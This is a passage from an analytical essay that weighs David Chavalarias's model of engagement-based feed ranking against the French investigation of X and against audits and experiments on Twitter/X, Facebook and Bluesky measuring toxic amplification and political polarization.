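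In their opening questions, the deputies asked Chavalarias about American cyber policy, the press and Brazil's suspension of X, but did not challenge his figures. Robin Berjon, a computer scientist who testified at the same session, proposed a different remedy, a shared public infrastructure on which users could choose between competing recommendation and moderation systems. Berjon said 43 million users already had access to something of this kind. Such an infrastructure would reduce an owner's power over the feed, but people would still sort themselves into camps if Larooij and Törnberg are right.

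### X's charge of bias

The dispute with X arose from a criminal case. The Paris prosecutor's office said its cybercrime section received two reports in January 2025, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior official (Parquet de Paris, 2025). Both alleged that X's algorithm was being used for foreign interference. After making checks and receiving contributions from French researchers it did not name, the office handed the investigation to the gendarmerie on 9 July.

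The prosecutors asked X for its algorithm ten days later, and X refused. According to *X says it won't cooperate with 'politically motivated' French probe*, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, X said the prosecutors also wanted real-time data and planned to have Chavalarias and Panahi analyse it. X accused both men of "open hostility towards X". It also objected to the prosecutors' use of organised crime charges, which could allow police to tap its employees' phones. Belanger (2025), in *Researcher threatens X with lawsuit after falsely linking him to French probe*, quotes X's statement that "a predetermined outcome is not a fair one" and its complaint that Chavalarias "spearheads" the "Escape X" campaign.

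X had a reasonable objection to Chavalarias as an expert in the criminal investigation of the company, because he had helped its users leave. The campaign, called HelloQuitteX in French, offers a tool that helps people move from X to other networks. The minister Véronique Louwagie described it to the Assemblée nationale as a participatory-science project run by his institute, but a research project can also be a campaign. At the 2026 hearing, Chavalarias called the current American political system "mafia-like", which is unlikely to have reassured X.

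The case against Panahi is weaker. NDTV reported that both researchers had been involved in HelloQuitteX, but Panahi denied any part in the investigation. He told Reuters that X had named him by mistake because of earlier projects with Chavalarias, none of which had "any hostile intent toward X". He threatened to sue for defamation if he received hate speech as a result. Chavalarias did not respond to Reuters, and X stood by its statement.

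The prosecutors said they had asked only for the algorithm and had offered a secure channel for investigators to view it confidentially. Belanger also points out that X blamed the investigation on one deputy, Éric Bothorel, although the prosecutors had cited two reports. Even if the objection to the two experts were sound, it would justify appointing different experts rather than withholding the algorithm from everyone.

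The case has since grown well beyond the algorithm. Prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. By then, PBS reported, the suspected offences included complicity in spreading sexual images of minors, sexual deepfakes and denial of crimes against humanity. Musk did not attend a voluntary interview on 20 April, according to DW, and has called the investigation politically motivated. Investigating judges took over the case on 7 May, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutors asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which would officially make them suspects. At the end of August, Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026) reported that the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was using a forthcoming book to call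 for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

Prosecutors in the criminal case suspect that someone deliberately tampered with a system, while Chavalarias and his coauthors use their simulation to argue that an engagement-ranked feed does harm when it works as designed. A verdict would therefore not show whether their model is right.

The authors' attitude to X is also separate from whether the model is valid. Their opinions may have influenced the paper's wording, such as its use of "toxic" for negative agents, and which assumptions seemed natural to them. But the data come from autumn 2021, a year before Musk bought Twitter, and anyone can use the replication files to run the simulation with other assumptions. Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of the paper itself. X called the researchers' work hostile, but the published accounts of its statement mention no error in the model.

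## What audits and experiments on real feeds show

In an audit published in 2023, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi also measured what Twitter showed real users. From autumn 2022 they recruited volunteers through the press, radio and Twitter advertising to install Horus, a browser extension that recorded the tweets on their screens. They then compared these tweets with what the accounts the volunteers followed had published, whether or not Twitter had shown it.

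They calculated the amplification of each kind of post, which is the same ratio as Γ, minus 1. An amplification of 0% means Twitter showed that kind of post in proportion to how often followed accounts published it.

| Tweets from followed accounts | Amplification |
|---|---|
| Toxic (insults, threats or obscenities) | +48.7% |
| Negative in sentiment | +5.8% |
| Positive in sentiment | +2.0% |
| Neutral in sentiment | −8.7% |
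| From accounts with fewer than 576 followers | +97.5% |
| From accounts with more than 110,000 followers | −9.8% |
| From accounts posting over ten times a day | −21.8% |

The figures on tone cover 14 January to 7 February 2023. Those on accounts come from 463 volunteers in March and early April.

Toxic tweets made up about 2.2% of what followed accounts published, so an amplification of 48.7% raises their share of the feed to about 3.3%, or one extra toxic tweet in every hundred. Negative tweets were amplified by 5.8%, much less than the 26% in the simulation. If 30% of the posts by followed accounts are negative, a feed of fifty posts would contain less than one extra negative post at 5.8% and about four at 26%.

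The two percentages measure different things. The 26% comes from Neg, the most negative of the simulated feeds. The model's figures on tone cover only political tweets, while the audit covered tweets on all subjects and classified them with a different language model, in three categories instead of two. The audit left out retweets and posts by strangers, which made up about 37% of the volunteers' feeds. Twitter also combined its predictions of engagement with hand-written rules, such as one that favoured recent tweets. The audit supports the direction of the model's main result (the 95% confidence interval for negative tweets runs from 3.5% to 8.1%), but these differences mean that 26% can't be used as an estimate for Twitter.

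The audit's engagement figures are also hard to reconcile with the model's mechanism. Across the platform, toxic tweets received more than twice as many replies and likes per view as other tweets, but 10 to 20% fewer retweets and quotes. The simulated recommender counted only sharing, so a system like it would tend to rank toxic tweets lower. If Twitter promoted toxic tweets for their engagement, it was probably because of replies and likes.

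### Who gained, and who was in the sample

Small accounts gained a lot on average, but each person's feed became concentrated on fewer accounts. The most active tenth of followed accounts wrote just over half of the tweets, while the most visible tenth filled more than 70% of the feed. Tweets from a user's own small community, which the researchers identified from who followed whom, appeared about twice as often as expected from their number.

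This did not always mean more political agreement. Volunteers on the left saw about 21% more from accounts that shared their politics. Those on the centre-right saw 24% less from like-minded accounts and 88% more from accounts further to the right, though this group had only 33 people. The model, in which the feed draws people towards their own side, fits the first result better than the second.

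The volunteers used Twitter on a computer. In return for taking part, they received a report on the political diversity of their feed, which probably attracted people interested in the subject. Bouchaud and his coauthors do not claim that their results apply to all Twitter users.

In an earlier month, from 9 December 2022 to 9 January 2023, the researchers measured a 32% amplification of toxic tweets with 101 volunteers. This and the later 48.7% appear to be the figures Chavalarias gave the French parliamentary inquiry when he attributed a rise to Musk's purchase of Twitter. But Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, before both measurements, and their confidence intervals overlap (22 to 43% and 38 to 61%). Toxic amplification may well have grown during Musk's first winter, but these figures don't show what it was before the purchase.

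### How the design of an audit changes its findings

In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) examined how much such results depend on the auditor's choices. They trained a program on the likes and retweets of Horus volunteers, used it to rank posts for 6,363 simulated users over fifteen days, and audited this artificial platform in different ways.

Many auditors use fake accounts that follow only a few dozen people. In the simulation, accounts following 10 to 100 others saw tweets with a median age of 2.8 hours in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours in the ranked one. With realistic numbers of followed accounts, the median ages were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours, so accounts that followed few others understated the gap by almost half. Short sessions overstate how much ranking reduces the diversity of authors. The reduction was 40% in the top ten tweets, but 30% in sessions of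 realistic length.

Averages over all users can also be misleading. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti separated users by their politics, they found that ranking mostly gave people more of the politicians they already agreed with. Far-left users were an exception, as they also saw more of those far-right politicians who shared their hostility to elites. Across the whole simulated population, ranking increased the visibility of far-right members of parliament by about 70%, which on its own looks like a bias towards the right.

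### Hostility on X and Bluesky

An American study from the same winter confirms the French finding on hostile posts by another method. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 users' ranked feeds and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users to judge the tweets. The feeds appear to be the same ones that Efstratiou and colleagues later used to study Musk's influence, so the two studies are not independent.

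The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. A standard deviation measures how much the tweets vary, and by convention 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets. They liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, but preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed.

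That last result matters because a company could answer Chavalarias that people get what they want. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-ranking about twenty tweets for each person by how much that person said they wanted to see them. Anger and hostility fell, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. A feed built on what people say they want might therefore be more pleasant but just as one-sided. The study also used only ten tweets from each feed, and such short sessions exaggerated differences in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation, although they measured the diversity of authors, not hostility.

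For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and asked them how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. A language model then identified the values expressed in posts. The accounts users followed tended to express values the users held (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts X promoted from those accounts tended to express values the users cared less about (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

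People's likes and reposts matched their values. Their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values, perhaps because people reply to argue. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues hypothesise that X learns from these arguments and shows people more posts to argue with. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, which would be about 65 of the 961 that the researchers could analyse. A post can also conflict with someone's values without being hostile, so the study supports Chavalarias indirectly at most.

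None of these researchers knew exactly what X's system was maximizing. William Brady's team avoided this problem by testing their own rankings on Bluesky, a network that lets users install custom feeds. Northwestern University (2026) describes the study, published in *Nature*, as evidence that engagement-based ranking amplifies toxic and emotionally charged political posts. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One was chronological, one ranked posts by engagement, and one reduced the weight of the accounts that engagement ranking tends to favour.

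The engagement feed showed more moral, emotional and group-related content than the chronological feed and, after the election, 57.3% more political posts. The third feed did not filter posts by content, but it showed less of this material and fewer toxic posts than the engagement feed. Its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

This is the best evidence that the objective itself changes what people see, but it does not fully match the simulation. Hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic posts. A small group of very active users supplied most of the reactions, and the ranking then spread the posts they had reacted to. But in Chavalarias's model, the typical user is drawn to negative posts. If Brady is right, a feed can become hostile even when most of its readers are not drawn to hostile posts.

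### Switching the ranking on and off

Evidence that feeds change people's attitudes is less consistent. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that these people spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarization. The reshare result fits especially poorly with Chavalarias's model, in which the feed is optimized for sharing and opinions spread through shared posts.

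For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Three quarters of them had been using the ranked feed before. For that group, switching to the chronological feed made no significant difference to political attitudes, as on Facebook.

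The other quarter, about 1,200 people, had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed, on an index of policy priorities and current events. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 20% of those who stayed, and 41% held a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, against 33%. The figures of 5 to 7% that Chavalarias gave the inquiry seem to come from this experiment. They apply only to people who had been avoiding the ranked feed. The researchers also say their sample is too small to test reliably for differences between groups such as independents.

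The ranked feed contained 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one, 27% more from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. Turning the ranking off would not remove these accounts from their feeds, which may explain why the Meta researchers found no effect. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways that make them easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

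The study gives Chavalarias's model mixed support. It shows that a commercial ranking can change political opinions, and that its influence can persist through the accounts people follow. But it found no effect on affective polarization, and opinions moved towards one side instead of apart. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, so it might have widened the distance from Democrats, whose views barely changed. The researchers did not measure fragmentation in Chavalarias's sense. They caution that effects may depend on a platform's owner, but they also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company.

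### Changing the amount of hostility

Other researchers have kept the ranking in place but changed how much hostile material it delivers. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version in *Science*, November 2025) reports an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the summer of 2024. A language model was used to identify political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

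After three days without any changes, the researchers moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others. A week later, they asked participants how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first group. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

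The experiment supports the link between a hostile feed and hostile feelings, which Chavalarias's model leaves out. It offers less evidence about why feeds become hostile. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. If that is generally true, an engagement-based system would tend to promote political posts, but not hostile ones over moderate ones. Piccardi and colleagues treat the engagement finding as exploratory, and it is hard to reconcile with the extra hostility that Milli's team found in Twitter's ranked feed.

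*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, with 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. The test compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, including ones that promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, partly because participants felt cooler towards their own side.

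With the alternative rankings, participants spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X. The existing ranking on X did not seem to maximize time spent, so a less divisive feed would not necessarily cost a company money. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences, and the alternative rankings had no detectable effect on empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence.

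In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement feed led users to overestimate how much people in their network disliked the other political side, according to Kellogg Insight. But users also underestimated their network's tolerance for toxic language, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting to it.

### Individual experiments and collective effects

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few hundred or a few thousand people, while everyone else kept the usual ranking. In the simulation, Chavalarias and colleagues changed the ranking for the whole population at once. This matters because much of their argument concerns how users affect one another. Users may write more negative posts to suit the ranking, as the Polish party did on Facebook, and a participant who switches to a chronological feed still receives those posts.

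Ranking also affects the chronological feeds used for comparison. Milli and colleagues point out that it influences which accounts people follow, and posts from those accounts then fill the chronological feed. Gauthier's experiment confirmed this effect on follows within seven weeks. A chronological feed today is therefore a poor guide to what people would see if platforms had never ranked posts by engagement, and comparisons with it may understate the effect of ranking.

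The experiments also measured different outcomes from those in the model. Most asked how people felt about the other party (affective polarization), and none measured ideological fragmentation. Their results on affective polarization therefore cannot confirm the simulation or directly refute it.

Slow, collective effects may not explain every null result, though. The simulations covered one or two months, no longer than most of these experiments, and still produced effects on opinion. Stray and colleagues expect their changes would have had larger effects if whole platforms had adopted them, because authors would adapt and less polarized users would share less polarizing posts. That is plausible, but they could not measure it. A proper test would change the ranking for entire communities, such as all the users in a region, and compare them with others over many months, which only the platforms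 could easily do.

### X's ranking since 2023

X's system has also changed since researchers collected these data. The French audit and the study by Milli's team describe Twitter in early 2023, and Gauthier's experiment took place that summer. Even the data that Epstein's team published in August 2026 were already almost two years old.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to that last study in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier confirmed that angry replies had caused people to see more "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, and said the largest cause was the system's prediction of replies. Bier also said that in July 2026 X had multiplied the weight of this prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends, and that ragebait had then fallen by an order of magnitude.

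Bier gave no data to support this claim, and X has not given Chavalarias the data he would need to check it. If the claim is true, it supports Chavalarias's argument in one respect, because changing a single weight would have transformed what people saw, much as the title of his paper suggests. But it also complicates his argument, because X would still have been ranking posts by predicted engagement. The choice of which reactions to reward, and from whom, could then matter as much as the decision to pursue engagement at all.
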